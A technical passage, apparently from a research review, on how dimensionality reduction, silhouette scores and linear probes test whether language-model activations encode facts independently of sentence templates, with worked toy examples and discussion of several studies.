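When w₁ is 97% and R is 98%, PCA keeps only a third of the variance outside the first component. Delisle and Tan found an extreme case in their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B, which explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

### Variance and importance

The toy example assumes that the template causes more spread than the fact. Experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) give reason to expect similar imbalances even between features that a network computes equally well.

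In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network they trained on lists of 32 binary inputs to compute two features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to compute both without error, even on new lists. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

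A plot of the first two components showed two clean clusters, defined entirely by the easy feature. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four components. Training the network on more easy features pushed the hard one into even later components.

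The network nonetheless used the low-variance representation. Shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the easy one. This took a smaller shift than for the easy feature because the hard feature's two values lay closer together.

Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning, since training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another part arose because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap vanished. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

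Templates will not necessarily explain more variance than facts, even though wording is available directly from the tokens and the model in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments learned facts about individuals only after a plateau. Lampinen and colleagues did not study recalled facts, and their results for transformers were mixed. They trained transformers with an encoder, which reads the input, and a separate decoder, which produces the output, to answer questions about English sentences. Sentence structure explained most of the variance at the end of the encoder. Just before the output, the identity of particular nouns explained more, apparently because a noun can take many values and a property such as singular or plural only two. A fact with a hundred possible targets might likewise explain a lot of the variance late in a model. They also found complete reversals, including in image networks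 that represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found a similar mismatch in pretrained language models. In GPT-2, two of the 768 dimensions captured 90% of the variance after the third block of layers. In Mistral, the top 128 PCA directions had a 4% overlap with the 128 directions that best matched the activations at a late layer to those at a middle one.

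### How many components to keep

Recent studies have kept quite different numbers of components. Behnia and colleagues kept 30 for their small models, Kazei kept 16, and Yao and colleagues kept 64. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, kept 128. They inserted errors into a model's written reasoning and trained probes to predict whether the model would follow the error. Before the reduction, they joined the activations from three token positions into lists of 10,752 numbers. At layer 22, the 128 components held 52.7% of the variance. The probes still did 13 to 29 percentage points better than always guessing the most common class, so PCA can discard nearly half the variance and leave a usable signal.

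The best way to justify a choice of k is to test other values. Kazei repeated the probes with 4, 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64 components, and the best accuracy across layers varied by no more than 5 points for any property. Yao and colleagues compared 64 components with the full space, using a probe along the difference between the two class averages, and its score changed by less than one percentage point. They did not report the same comparison for their trained probes.

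Yao and colleagues also infer that the components after the 64th matter little, even in total, because the 64th held well under 1% of the variance. This does not follow, since 1,000 more components holding 0.05% each would together hold half the variance. Their direct comparison with the full space is much better evidence.

A rule such as "keep 90% of the variance" can keep very different numbers of components in different models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, models with very large activations needed one or two components to reach between 50% and 90% of the variance at the affected layers, whereas other models needed hundreds at every layer. The same rule could therefore remove the fact from one model's activations and leave another's almost unchanged.

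Stable accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the reduced space contains the directions the model uses. Kazei examined one direction that made Qwen3-1.7B begin its answer with a refusal when added to the activation. Its cosine with the closest direction in the 16-component space was only 0.37, and reaching 0.5 took about 60 components. Yet adding this direction to the probe did not improve its predictions. A k large enough for measuring whether information is readable may therefore be too small for experiments that patch activations within the PCA subspace.

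The researcher should choose the number of components, k, without looking at the test templates, so that they remain a fair test of whether the probe works on new templates. One way is to leave out each training template in turn, train the probe on the others, and pick the k that gives the best results on the left-out templates.

### Fitting PCA on the training templates

The average m and the directions W are estimated from data. If the researcher computes them from all the sentences, those in the test template affect which directions PCA keeps, so the template is no longer fully new to the probe, even though PCA never uses the labels. Kazei recomputed both the rescaling and the PCA from the training questions in each round of testing, and kept them fixed when applying a probe to a different dataset.

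To test whether the probe transfers across templates, the researcher must hold out whole templates. A random split of the sentences would put every template in both the training and test sets. With five templates, the researcher instead fits PCA and the probe on four and applies both unchanged to the fifth. Jia and Mu took a similar precaution by keeping all the continuations of one question in the same group.

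PCA fitted only on the training templates discards directions along which their activations varied little. If a new template encodes the fact partly along those directions, the probe may fail even though the information was in the original activations. Repeating the test in the full space, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting, helps to show whether the failure comes from the reduction or the representation.

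All the templates must share one PCA. Separate PCAs would project each template's activations onto different axes, so a probe trained on one template would receive unrelated numbers when tested on another.

Researchers usually fit a separate PCA for each layer. Layers differ in their average activation and in scale, so the first components of a shared PCA would capture those differences. A shared PCA is still useful for plotting how an activation changes from layer to layer on common axes, provided the researcher first centres and rescales each layer.

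Using the same k at every layer affects the layers differently, though. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimated the local dimension of activations from the distances between neighbouring ones. The estimate dropped in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base as the model worked through mathematics problems. If 16 components describe a middle layer well and an early one badly, probe accuracy may rise from the early layer to the middle one partly because of PCA. Testing several values of k at several depths would reveal this.

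### Using the labels to choose directions

Since the trouble with PCA is that it ignores the labels, several methods bring them in.

The researcher averages each fact's activations over all the training templates and runs PCA on the averages. In a full grid, the template parts cancel. In the toy example, magnesium averages to (0, 1) and aluminium to (0, −1), so the only component is the fact axis. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) similarly ran PCA on averages of activations recorded during games, because PCA over every individual game would have mixed variance from games, layers and conditions.

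Partial least squares (PLS) chooses its first direction to have the greatest covariance with the label y, which makes it proportional to Xᵀy for centred data (Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026, *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*). It then removes what that direction accounts for and repeats the search. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, applied PLS to Llama 2 13B's activations at the last token of the name in questions such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?" Seven PLS components predicted the birth year the model would give with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Regression on PCA components found no comparably small set.

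PCA sometimes does about as well as PLS, which uses labels. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the first PCA component and the first PLS direction predicted the order in which a text introduces its entities about equally well. The labels add little when the property of interest is the largest source of variation in the activations.

**Linear discriminant analysis (LDA).** For two facts, LDA takes the difference between their average activations and multiplies it by the inverse of Σ, the covariance of the activations within each fact:

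w = Σ⁻¹(average for magnesium − average for aluminium)

LDA lowers the weight of directions that vary a lot while the fact stays the same, such as the template axis. This helps when the facts are unevenly distributed across templates. Suppose magnesium appears in 80% of template A's sentences and 20% of template B's, and both templates are equally common. The fact averages then differ by 3.6 on the template axis and by 2 on the fact axis. PLS and PCA on fact averages both follow that difference, so the direction they find is closer to the template axis than to the fact axis. If every activation also has random noise with a variance of 0.25 on each axis, LDA gives the template axis a weight of 0.6 and the fact axis a weight of 8.

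Kazei observed the same contrast in a real model. The difference between the average activations for refusals and for wrong answers had 96% of its length in the plane of the first two PCA components. The trained probe, which approximated the LDA direction, had 47% of its length in that plane and pointed 63° away from the difference of averages. LDA has to invert Σ, which is impossible when there are fewer sentences than dimensions, so researchers often run PCA first or add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ.

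All three methods can find a pattern in noise, because with thousands of dimensions some direction will match the labels by chance. The researcher must therefore fit them on the training templates alone. To test significance, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki shuffle the labels many times and recompute every step that depends on them, including the choice of directions, before comparing predictions on held-out data. They also warn against interpreting a single PLS component, since rotating the components within their shared subspace leaves the predictions unchanged. A supervised reduction selects directions that separate the facts, which partly explains any tight grouping by fact among the training sentences. Only sentences in held-out templates can therefore provide a fair silhouette score.

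## Measuring whether activations group by fact or by template

To calculate a silhouette score, the researcher labels every activation, either with its fact or with its template, and computes two distances for each:

- a is the average distance to the other activations with the same label.
- b is the average distance to the activations with some other label, using whichever label makes that average smallest.

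The activation's score is then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the layer's score is the average of s over all its activations. It approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, lies near 0 when they overlap, and turns negative when activations are on average closer to another group than to their own. Multiplying every distance by the same constant changes nothing, so layers with larger activations do not score higher for that reason.

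*Silhouettes* (Rousseeuw, 1987) proposed the silhouette score as a check on clustering algorithms, which return as many groups as the user asks for even if the data contain none. A test of template invariance takes its groups from the experiment's own labels instead of an algorithm, and the researcher scores the same activations twice, once grouped by fact and once by template. *LASA* (2026) computes a similar pair of scores for each layer of a language model, grouping activations by meaning instead of fact and by language instead of template.

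Suppose an activation has two numbers, with facts 4 apart on the first and templates 1 apart on the second:

| | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Aluminium | (4, 0) | (4, 1) |

Fact labels group magnesium in template A with magnesium in template B, which is 1 away, so a = 1. The two aluminium points are 4 and √17 ≈ 4.12 away, so b = 4.06 and s = 3.06 / 4.06 ≈ 0.75. Template labels group magnesium in template A with aluminium in template A, which is 4 away, so a = 4. The points in template B are 1 and 4.12 away, so b = 2.56 and s = −1.44 / 4 ≈ −0.36. The other three points have the same values by symmetry.

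The fact score is therefore about 0.75 and the template score about −0.36. The negative score means only that changing the fact moves an activation further than changing the template does. The template can still be read without error from each activation's second number, which is 0 in A and 1 in B. Rousseeuw noted that joining distinct clusters under one label makes *a* large and *s* small, and a template label joins every fact that the template carries.

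### How the score relates to transfer

In the toy arrangements from the earlier sections, the fact score only loosely follows how well a probe transfers. In the last row, the template shifts the activation by 3 or −3 instead of 1 or −1.

| Arrangement | Fact score | Template score | Does a probe transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template absent | 1.00 | −0.50 | Yes |
| Shared | 0.17 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Flipped | −0.29 | 0.17 | No, always wrong |
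| Shared, large template part | −0.31 | 0.68 | Yes |

The last two fact scores are nearly equal, although the probe always fails in one arrangement and always succeeds in the other. A low fact score therefore doesn't show whether a probe transfers across templates. A score close to 1 is more informative if every fact appears in every template, because the score can then be that high only if each fact's activations stay close together across templates.

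The scores also depend on the number of sentences per pairing of fact and template. If each of the four points in the worked example stands for 250 identical activations instead of one, the fact score rises from 0.75 to 0.88 and the template score from −0.36 to 0.22. The distances between the four locations are unchanged, but about half of the other activations in each activation's group now share both its fact and its template and lie at distance zero, which roughly halves *a*. Two experiments with different numbers of sentences per pairing can therefore produce template scores of opposite sign for the same geometry.

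### A test bed with abstract facts

Behnia and colleagues applied both scores to small transformers whose training data they controlled completely. Each sequence contains 50 tokens from a vocabulary made up of three filler tokens, 100 sources and 100 targets. They paired the sources and targets at random to make 100 facts. The filler follows a Markov chain, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. All 10 templates put the source in the first half of the sequence and the target in the second.

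The main model has four layers, four attention heads per layer and 32-dimensional activations. It trains on ordinary next-token prediction for 30,000 steps, with 64 sequences per step, or about 19,000 sequences per fact. Nothing in the data marks a token as part of a fact. Most results are averages over three runs with different random data and starting weights.

The researchers built three versions of the templates: one in which only the slot positions differ between templates, one in which only the filler probabilities differ, and one in which both differ.

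They vary *diversity*, the fraction of the templates in which each fact appears during training. At 0.1 each fact appears in one template, and at 0.9 it appears in nine, chosen at random for each fact. Each fact and each template appears in training about the same number of times at every setting, so only the combinations change. The combinations left out of training are the unseen pairings, which make up 90% of all fact-template combinations at a diversity of 0.1 and 10% at 0.9.

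To test recall, the researchers give the model the first 25 tokens, which include the source, and let it generate the other 25. They count the fact as recalled if the correct target appears and no other source or target does. They also measure whether the model puts a fact token in the target slot and filler everywhere else, and whether its filler follows the template's probabilities.

On seen pairings, every model eventually did all of this perfectly. Higher diversity delayed recall, only slightly when the templates differed in their slots alone, and hardly affected the other measures. On unseen pairings, the outcome of low diversity depended on what varied between the templates:

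| Templates differ in | Placing the target | Following the filler statistics | Recalling the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler only | Little affected | Worsens with long training | Slightly delayed |
| Slots only | Slows or fails | Little affected | Fails severely |
| Both | Slows or fails | Worsens with long training | Fails |

As Behnia and colleagues suggest, a fixed target slot seems to protect recall because the target is always in the same position. When the slot varies between templates and each fact has only one template during training, the source token alone predicts the target's position. That association fails when a fact is paired with a template it didn't appear in during training.

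After about 3,000 training steps, models trained with intermediate diversity had the best recall on unseen pairings. By 16,000 steps the high-diversity models had caught up, while the lowest-diversity models had improved little further, except where the slots were fixed. The high-diversity models that did badly early on were about as bad on seen pairings as on unseen ones, so they needed more training. Low-diversity models failed on unseen pairings despite almost perfect recall on seen ones.

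Models with one and ten layers failed at recall in the same way at the lowest diversity, although the deeper ones learned faster. The architecture allows a solution, since the same model found one when trained on more varied combinations. In a smaller experiment with three facts and three templates, even a one-layer model recalled every unseen pairing after high-diversity training but not after low-diversity training. Weights that handle every pairing also minimise the loss on the seen ones, but at low diversity, training settles on other weights that fit the seen pairings equally well.

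### Retraining the output layer and transplanting modules

To find where the failure arises, Behnia and colleagues first retrained only the *unembedding*, the final matrix that turns an activation into a score for each possible next token. This matrix is linear, so retraining it resembles fitting a linear probe at the positions where the model makes predictions.

Researchers froze all but the unembedding of a model trained at a diversity of 0.1, then fitted a new unembedding on data with a diversity of 0.9. Even with nine templates per fact to learn from, the new unembedding barely improved performance on unseen pairings. The final activations evidently did not hold the target in a form that one linear readout could use across templates.

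In the reverse experiment, the other layers were trained at a diversity of 0.9 and frozen, and a new unembedding was then fitted at 0.1. It performed perfectly on the pairings missing from its own training data, so a readout fitted to one template per fact transferred to the other nine. The frozen layers had already been trained on each fact with at least eight of those nine templates, so most of these pairings were new only to the readout. Unfreezing the layers and continuing to train at low diversity damaged them, and performance dropped.

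In a further series of experiments, the researchers trained new models at a diversity of 0.1 after copying in one or more parts of a model trained at 0.9. They kept copied weights frozen. For attention, they supplied the good model's attention patterns during each calculation. These are the results after 10,000 steps, for templates that differ in both slots and filler:

| Part taken from the high-diversity model | Target placed correctly | Fact recalled |
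|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 47.6% |
| MLPs | 57.1% | 36.7% |
| Unembedding | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| Attention patterns | 97.1% | 32.0% |
| Token embeddings | 99.4% | 5.4% |
| Attention patterns and unembedding | 99.1% | 83.5% |
| Token embeddings and unembedding | 99.5% | 88.8% |
| All three | 99.9% | 96.3% |

With either good attention patterns or good token embeddings, the model could place the target correctly, but it also needed a good unembedding to recall which target belonged there. A good unembedding alone brought a temporary gain, which Behnia and colleagues interpret as faster learning, but recall still failed at the end of training. They also attribute the slowness of high-diversity training to the unembedding, because recall improved at about the same pace at every diversity level once they froze a good one.

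The figure for token embeddings was only 5.4%, even though they came from a model that had recalled the facts and so must distinguish the 100 sources from one another. Starting with well-separated source vectors did not lead the new model to connect each source with its target in unfamiliar templates.

### Fact and template scores in the hidden layers

For the clustering analysis, Behnia and colleagues generated 250 sequences for each of the 1,000 pairings, seen and unseen, and recorded the activation at the source position after every layer, giving 250,000 activations per layer. They kept 30 principal components and calculated the silhouette score with *silhouette_score* from the Python library scikit-learn. A full calculation at this size involves about 31 billion pairs, but the function can instead estimate the result from a random sample.

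The paper plots the scores against diversity, for templates that differ only in their slots. One set of scores uses the seen pairings alone, and another pools the seen and unseen pairings. Behnia and colleagues report three trends:

1. At every layer, activations group more strongly by fact than by template.
2. The fact scores are about the same with and without the unseen pairings.
3. As diversity rises, the template scores drift towards zero or below it, while the fact scores remain roughly stable.

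They conclude that the model represents facts independently of its training templates, and that training on more templates gradually removes template details from the representation.

### Why facts would dominate anyway

The activations may group mainly by fact simply because each fact has its own source token. That token's embedding can persist through all four layers and group the activations by fact even if the model recalls nothing. Each source also has exactly one target, so labelling by source and labelling by target produce the same groups. We therefore can't tell from the fact score whether the activations contain the target.

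The templates in this analysis are also unusually similar. They use the same three filler tokens with the same probabilities, so at the source position they differ only in how far into the sequence the source appears. Invariance here means that the activation changes little when the source moves to another position. English templates also differ in vocabulary and grammar. The version with varied filler would have been closer to English templates, but still very different from them.

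PCA has almost no effect on the scores here, because cutting 32 dimensions to 30 removes only the two directions with the least variance, which together hold at most 2/32, or about 6%, of the total. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether 30 components would preserve facts and templates in a model with thousands of dimensions, where PCA would remove far more of them.

The two labellings also produce different numbers of groups, with 100 groups of 2,500 activations by fact and 10 groups of 25,000 by template when all pairings are included. For the fact score, b is the distance to the nearest of 99 other groups. At most 33 points can be equally far apart in 32 dimensions, so some of the 100 facts must be closer together than others. This crowding tends to lower the fact score, which makes its lead over the template score more convincing as a finding about distances.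 But each template group mixes 100 facts, so its average distances depend largely on differences between facts.

### What a template score near zero allows

An idealised version of the experiment shows how much template information can remain. Suppose all 100 facts are equally far apart, all 10 templates shift the activation by equal distances at right angles to the facts, and the 250 activations for each pairing are identical. The scores then depend only on how far apart the templates are compared with the facts:

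| Template distance ÷ fact distance | Fact score | Template score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| 1/4 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| 1/10 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

A linear probe could identify the template perfectly in every row. For small shifts, the template score is roughly half the square of the ratio, so it falls much faster than the shift. The score can therefore be near zero even when the template's effect is a quarter as large as the difference between facts.

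The model's behaviour is stronger evidence that template information remains somewhere. When templates differ only in their slots and a fact appears in nine of them, neither the source token nor the filler indicates where the target should go, so the model has to work it out from the source's position. It does so perfectly on seen pairings, even at the diversity levels where the template score is lowest. The model may not need template information at the source token in every layer, but it could not do the task if training had removed that information entirely.

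*Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* (Rautenstrauch and Ohler, 2025) examines a related weakness of the score when it is used on measurements of individual cells from several laboratories or donors. Researchers want such data to group by cell type and not by batch, much as a template-invariant representation groups by fact and not by template. Many have treated a batch score near zero as evidence that the batches mix.

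The template score can miss separation between templates because b uses only the nearest other group. If templates A and B overlap in one place and C and D overlap far away, every activation is as close to another template as to its own, so the score is about zero, although A and B are completely separate from C and D. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found this pattern in bone-marrow data with four samples from two sites, where a widely used version of the score gave a better result for the data with the stronger batch effects. The same could happen with source slots if a model represents neighbouring positions similarly, since slots 7 and 8 might overlap while slots 7 and 20 remain far apart.

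### Seen and unseen pairings

The fact score is similar with and without unseen pairings, but this similarity is much more informative at a diversity of 0.1 than at 0.9. At 0.9, seen pairings supply 90% of the pooled activations, so the two scores would be similar even if the unseen pairings behaved rather differently. At 0.1, unseen pairings supply 90%. Including them expands each fact's group from one template to all ten, yet the fact score stays roughly the same. The unseen pairings evidently do not scatter a fact's source activations very far compared with the distances between facts. Scoring the unseen activations separately would show this more directly than the pooled average does.

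At a diversity of 0.1, the seen pairings alone cannot test invariance, because each fact occurs in only one template. The template score for these pairings is also misleading. Each template has about ten facts that occur in no other template, so an activation's own fact makes up about a tenth of its group. In the idealised geometry, with facts 4 apart and no template effect, a is then about 3.6 and b is 4, which gives a template score of 0.10. At a diversity of 0.2, every fact also occurs in a second template, and this spurious score drops to about zero.

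Some of the decline in the template score for seen pairings could therefore come from the design of the grid. The pooled scores include every fact in every template at every diversity level, so a decline in those scores must come from the models.

Clustering and recall differ most clearly at the lowest diversity. The clustering scores come from templates that differ only in their slots. In that condition, recall on unseen pairings fails severely at a diversity of 0.1, but the fact groups, including activations from unseen pairings, are about as distinct as at 0.9. The activations can encode the source in much the same way in every slot even when the model fails to produce the target. Tight grouping by fact at the source position is therefore not evidence that the model can use the fact in a new template.

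The experiment supports the claim that as facts appear in more slots during training, differences between slots account for less of the distance between source activations, relative to differences between facts. Exposure can't explain this change, because the number of sequences per fact and per template stays about the same. The change also fits with the better recall of high-diversity models, and with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that reworded and shuffled biographies make attributes easier to read from a name.

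The clustering scores alone do not show that the weaker template grouping causes the better recall, because some other change could cause both. The same appendix reports one candidate. Behnia and colleagues switched off one attention head at a time and measured how much the model's score for the correct target fell. At a diversity of 0.1, the effect was spread over many heads, with none clearly important for any fact. At 0.9, certain heads strongly affected particular facts. More varied training therefore changed how the model retrieves targets as well as how it represents sources.

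### Making the scores more informative

Calculating the template score separately within each fact removes the distances between facts from the comparison. In the four-point example, suppose each pairing has several activations about 0.1 apart. Among the magnesium activations, a is then about 0.1 and b about 1, so the template score is 0.9 instead of a value near or below zero. The version of the score used in biology, which Rautenstrauch and Ohler criticise, already makes this adjustment by calculating the score within each cell type. They also average over all the other groups instead of using only the nearest, and recommend cosine distance, which compares the directions of vectors but not their lengths. With these changes, the score ranked all their single-cell datasets correctly.

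This method needs several different activations for each pairing of fact and template. Behnia and colleagues have 250 per pairing, because the filler varies from one sequence to the next. A fixed English template gives only one activation for magnesium at a given token, so there are no distances to measure within the group. Rousseeuw sets the score of such an activation to zero by convention, which could be mistaken here for perfect mixing. The researcher can write small variations of each template, or use a different method and train a probe to identify the template.

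The average can also hide a problem with a single template. If one template in ten produces very large activations, for instance because it puts the source first in the text, every fact's group contains some activations far from the rest. These large distances then dominate both a and b, and the fact score falls to about zero however well the other nine templates separate the facts. Rousseeuw gives an example of the opposite error, in which seven identical points and one distant outlier receive an average of 0.88. He warns that a high average can be misleading and recommends plotting the individual scores for each group.

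A comparison with random labels helps show what silhouette score to expect from the number and size of the groups alone. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) grouped activations from language models solving mathematics problems and compared each grouping with 200 random ones of the same sizes. The true grouping scored higher than every random one in all 40 combinations of model and problem set, although its scores were modest, from 0.12 to 0.32.

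That comparison is rather lenient, because the groups came from k-means, which forms compact groups and would usually beat random labels even on data with no structure. Random labels are a fairer baseline for the fact and template labels, which come from the experiment. With 250,000 activations, however, even a tiny difference from the baseline would be statistically significant, so the size of the score still matters. Random labels also don't control for the source token's embedding, which distinguishes the real facts but not the shuffled ones.

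Another approach is to cluster the activations without labels and then measure how well the clusters match the facts. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found that such measures of agreement ranked their datasets more reliably than the silhouette score did for cell types. On the test bed, this would mean forming 100 clusters and checking whether each contains a single fact in all ten templates.

This kind of agreement may still not match probe accuracy. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained image classifiers on broad categories and tested whether the hidden layers also separated the finer categories within them. In one network, linear probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, while cluster quality went up and down between neighbouring layers. The layers with the best probe accuracy did not necessarily have the best clusters. Clustering depends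 on all the directions in which activations vary, but a probe can ignore most of them.

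## Training linear probes and testing them on new templates

A linear probe tests transfer more directly than a silhouette score does. The result depends on the type of probe and on what the test sentences share with the training sentences.

### Three common probes

Logistic regression, ridge regression and the difference of class means all compute a score of the form w · h + b but set w and b differently.

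Logistic regression turns the score into a probability that the answer is yes:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training finds the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ log(probability given to the correct label) + λ|w|²

The first term is large when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong class. The second term penalizes large weights, which matters when there are fewer sentences than dimensions. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this form and chooses λ on a separate set of development sentences. For more than two classes, the probe has a weight vector and a constant for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds change linearly with the activation.

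Ridge regression predicts a number y, such as an atomic number, by minimising

Σ (y − w · h − b)² + λ|w|²

For centred data, the ridge regression solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the activations. The method assumes that equal steps in y correspond to equal steps along one direction in activation space. If the activations for heavy elements are closer together along that direction than those for lighter elements, ridge regression will predict their atomic numbers inaccurately even when it ranks them correctly.

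The difference of class means needs no optimisation:

w = μ₁ − μ₀, b = −w · (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes. This is the best linear probe if both classes are equally common and scatter equally in every direction. If the scatter differs by direction, LDA corrects for it.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why logistic regression and the difference of means can disagree. Suppose the fact changes only the first number of an activation, by 1 or −1, while the template changes both numbers together, by 2 or −2:

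| Mg in A | Al in A | Mg in B | Al in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) |

The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the direction of the fact. But the template also affects the first number, so this probe misclassifies aluminium as magnesium in template A and magnesium as aluminium in template B. Logistic regression with a very weak penalty gives the direction (1, −1), which cancels the template's effect and scores every magnesium sentence 1 and every aluminium sentence −1.

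A third template can reverse the ranking of the two probes. If template C adds 3 to the second number alone, magnesium lies at (1, 3) and aluminium at (−1, 3). The difference-of-means probe classifies both correctly. The logistic probe scores them −2 and −4, so it classifies both as aluminium. Its weight on the second number cancelled the shift in A and B, but in C it lowers both scores by 3.

The logistic probe still ranks magnesium above aluminium in C, and only its threshold is wrong. Researchers can detect this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sentence from the positive class scores higher than one from the negative class. In C the accuracy is 50% but the AUROC is 1. An AUROC near 0 would mean the order has reversed. Researchers should calculate the AUROC separately for each template, because pooling templates with different shifts can make a wrong threshold look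 like a wrong ranking.

### Four ways to split the sentences

The label determines whether a probe can be tested on new facts. A probe that identifies the fact itself has one class per fact, so it has no weights for facts absent from its training data. Testing on new facts is possible if the label is shared by many facts, such as a city's continent, or is a number, such as atomic number.

Suppose a researcher puts 40 cities into five templates, which gives 200 sentences, and trains a probe for the continent. There are four ways to choose the test sentences:

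| Test sentences | City in training? | Template in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Usually | Yes |
| New facts | No | Yes |
| New templates | Yes | No |
| Both new | No | No |

With a random split, nearly every test sentence closely resembles a training sentence, such as one about the same city in another template. The probe may have learned which continent goes with each city's name, which looks much the same in all five templates.

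Testing on new templates alone doesn't rule out memorisation. Because the hidden states have far more dimensions than there are cities, the probe can usually learn any assignment of cities to continents. If the name's embedding persists in the new template, the probe will pass the test even if the model doesn't represent continents. Testing on new cities rules out this memorisation, but the probe may still rely on a direction specific to its training templates. Only a test on new cities in new templates shows that the same direction encodes the continent across both.

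One probe can provide three of these tests. If it trains on 30 cities in four templates (120 sentences), the remaining 80 sentences include 40 where only the city is new, 30 where only the template is new and 10 where both are new. Ten sentences are too few for a precise estimate. The researcher can instead divide the cities into four groups and train a separate probe for each combination of group and template, holding out both. This takes 20 probes and tests each of the 200 sentences once on a probe that has seen neither its city nor its template.

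Related sentences need to stay in the same data split. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), the researchers trained ridge probes to predict how relevant a document is to a search query, then applied them to documents in other languages. Within each language, they kept all data for each query in the same split. They also used validation queries to choose the penalty and the layer, since choosing them with the test labels would inflate the result.

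*Causal Tongue-Tie* used a similar safeguard. The researchers trained a probe on causal questions whose answers agree with common sense, chose the layer using only those questions, and froze the probe. They then applied it to 80 questions whose text stipulates the opposite of common sense, for instance that smoking prevents lung cancer. Accuracy was at least 0.969 in all eight models. It was still above 0.919 at two layers the researchers had fixed in advance, so the choice of layer explains little of the success.

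### When a fixed probe carries over

The division of an activation into parts, which the first section introduced for two facts and two templates, works for a full grid of any size:

h = m + f + t + i + noise

The overall mean is m. The fact part f is the fact's average over all templates, minus m, and the template part t is the template's average over all facts, minus m. The interaction i is the average for one fact-template pairing, minus m, f and t. The noise is the difference between a single sentence's representation and the average for its pairing. For a shared label such as "metal", f is the part common to all metals, and the noise includes the differences between metals.

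Applying a probe to each part gives

score = (w · m + b + w · f) + w · t + w · i + w · noise

The bracketed term is the same in every template. If its sign gives the correct label for every fact and its absolute value is at least γ, the probe is right whenever the other three terms sum to less than γ in absolute value. A template part at right angles to w does not affect the score, even if its length is 50. If w has length 1, a template part of length 3 along w changes the score by 3, which can cause errors when γ is 2. As in the two-fact case, the template part shifts the scores of all facts in a template equally, so it can move them across the threshold but cannot change their order. The interaction can also change their order.

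In a balanced grid, the variance of the activations divides exactly into the average squared lengths of f, t, i and the noise. These are the shares for the toy arrangements from earlier sections, which have no noise:

| Arrangement | Fact | Template | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template absent | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shared | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Shared, large template part | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Flipped | 0% | 50% | 50% |

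The last two rows had almost the same silhouette score for facts but very different interaction shares. The interaction should be compared with the fact part, not with the total. If the template accounts for 90% of the variance and the fact and interaction for 5% each, f and i are equally long, so the formula for α in the first section gives 0 and transfer is at chance, even though the interaction is only a small share of the total. Calculating the shares for the probe's scores instead of the whole activations shows how much each part affects that probe.

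An interaction may also follow a regular pattern. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) modelled sentences such as "the linguist will see the chef" by multiplying a vector for each word by a vector for its grammatical role and adding the products. After a linear transformation, the sum accounted for more than 60% of the variance in representations at the full stop in three language models. From the fitted model, they calculated probes for the subject, verb and object that were largely as accurate as trained ones. Under this scheme, a probe for subjects could fail on objects even though one rule relates the directions for both. They studied roles within a fixed template, so it remains to be tested whether different templates follow a similar rule.

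### A template that reverses the fact

The flipped arrangement puts magnesium at (1, 1) in template A and (−1, −1) in template B, and aluminium at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Its fact part is zero, so all the information about the element is in the interaction. Each template's probe misclassifies both elements on the other template, and no single linear probe classifies all four points correctly. To do so, a probe would have to give magnesium a positive average score and aluminium a negative one. But a linear probe's average score equals its score at the average activation, which is (0, 0) for both elements, so their average scores must be equal. The same argument holds in any number of dimensions whenever two facts have the same average activation over the templates.

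Multiplying the two numbers solves the problem, since the product is 1 for magnesium and −1 for aluminium in both templates. A nonlinear probe could therefore succeed, but the probe itself would be combining the template with the reversed signal.

Negation causes a reversal of this kind in language models. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described the activation at the end of a true or false statement as

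h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

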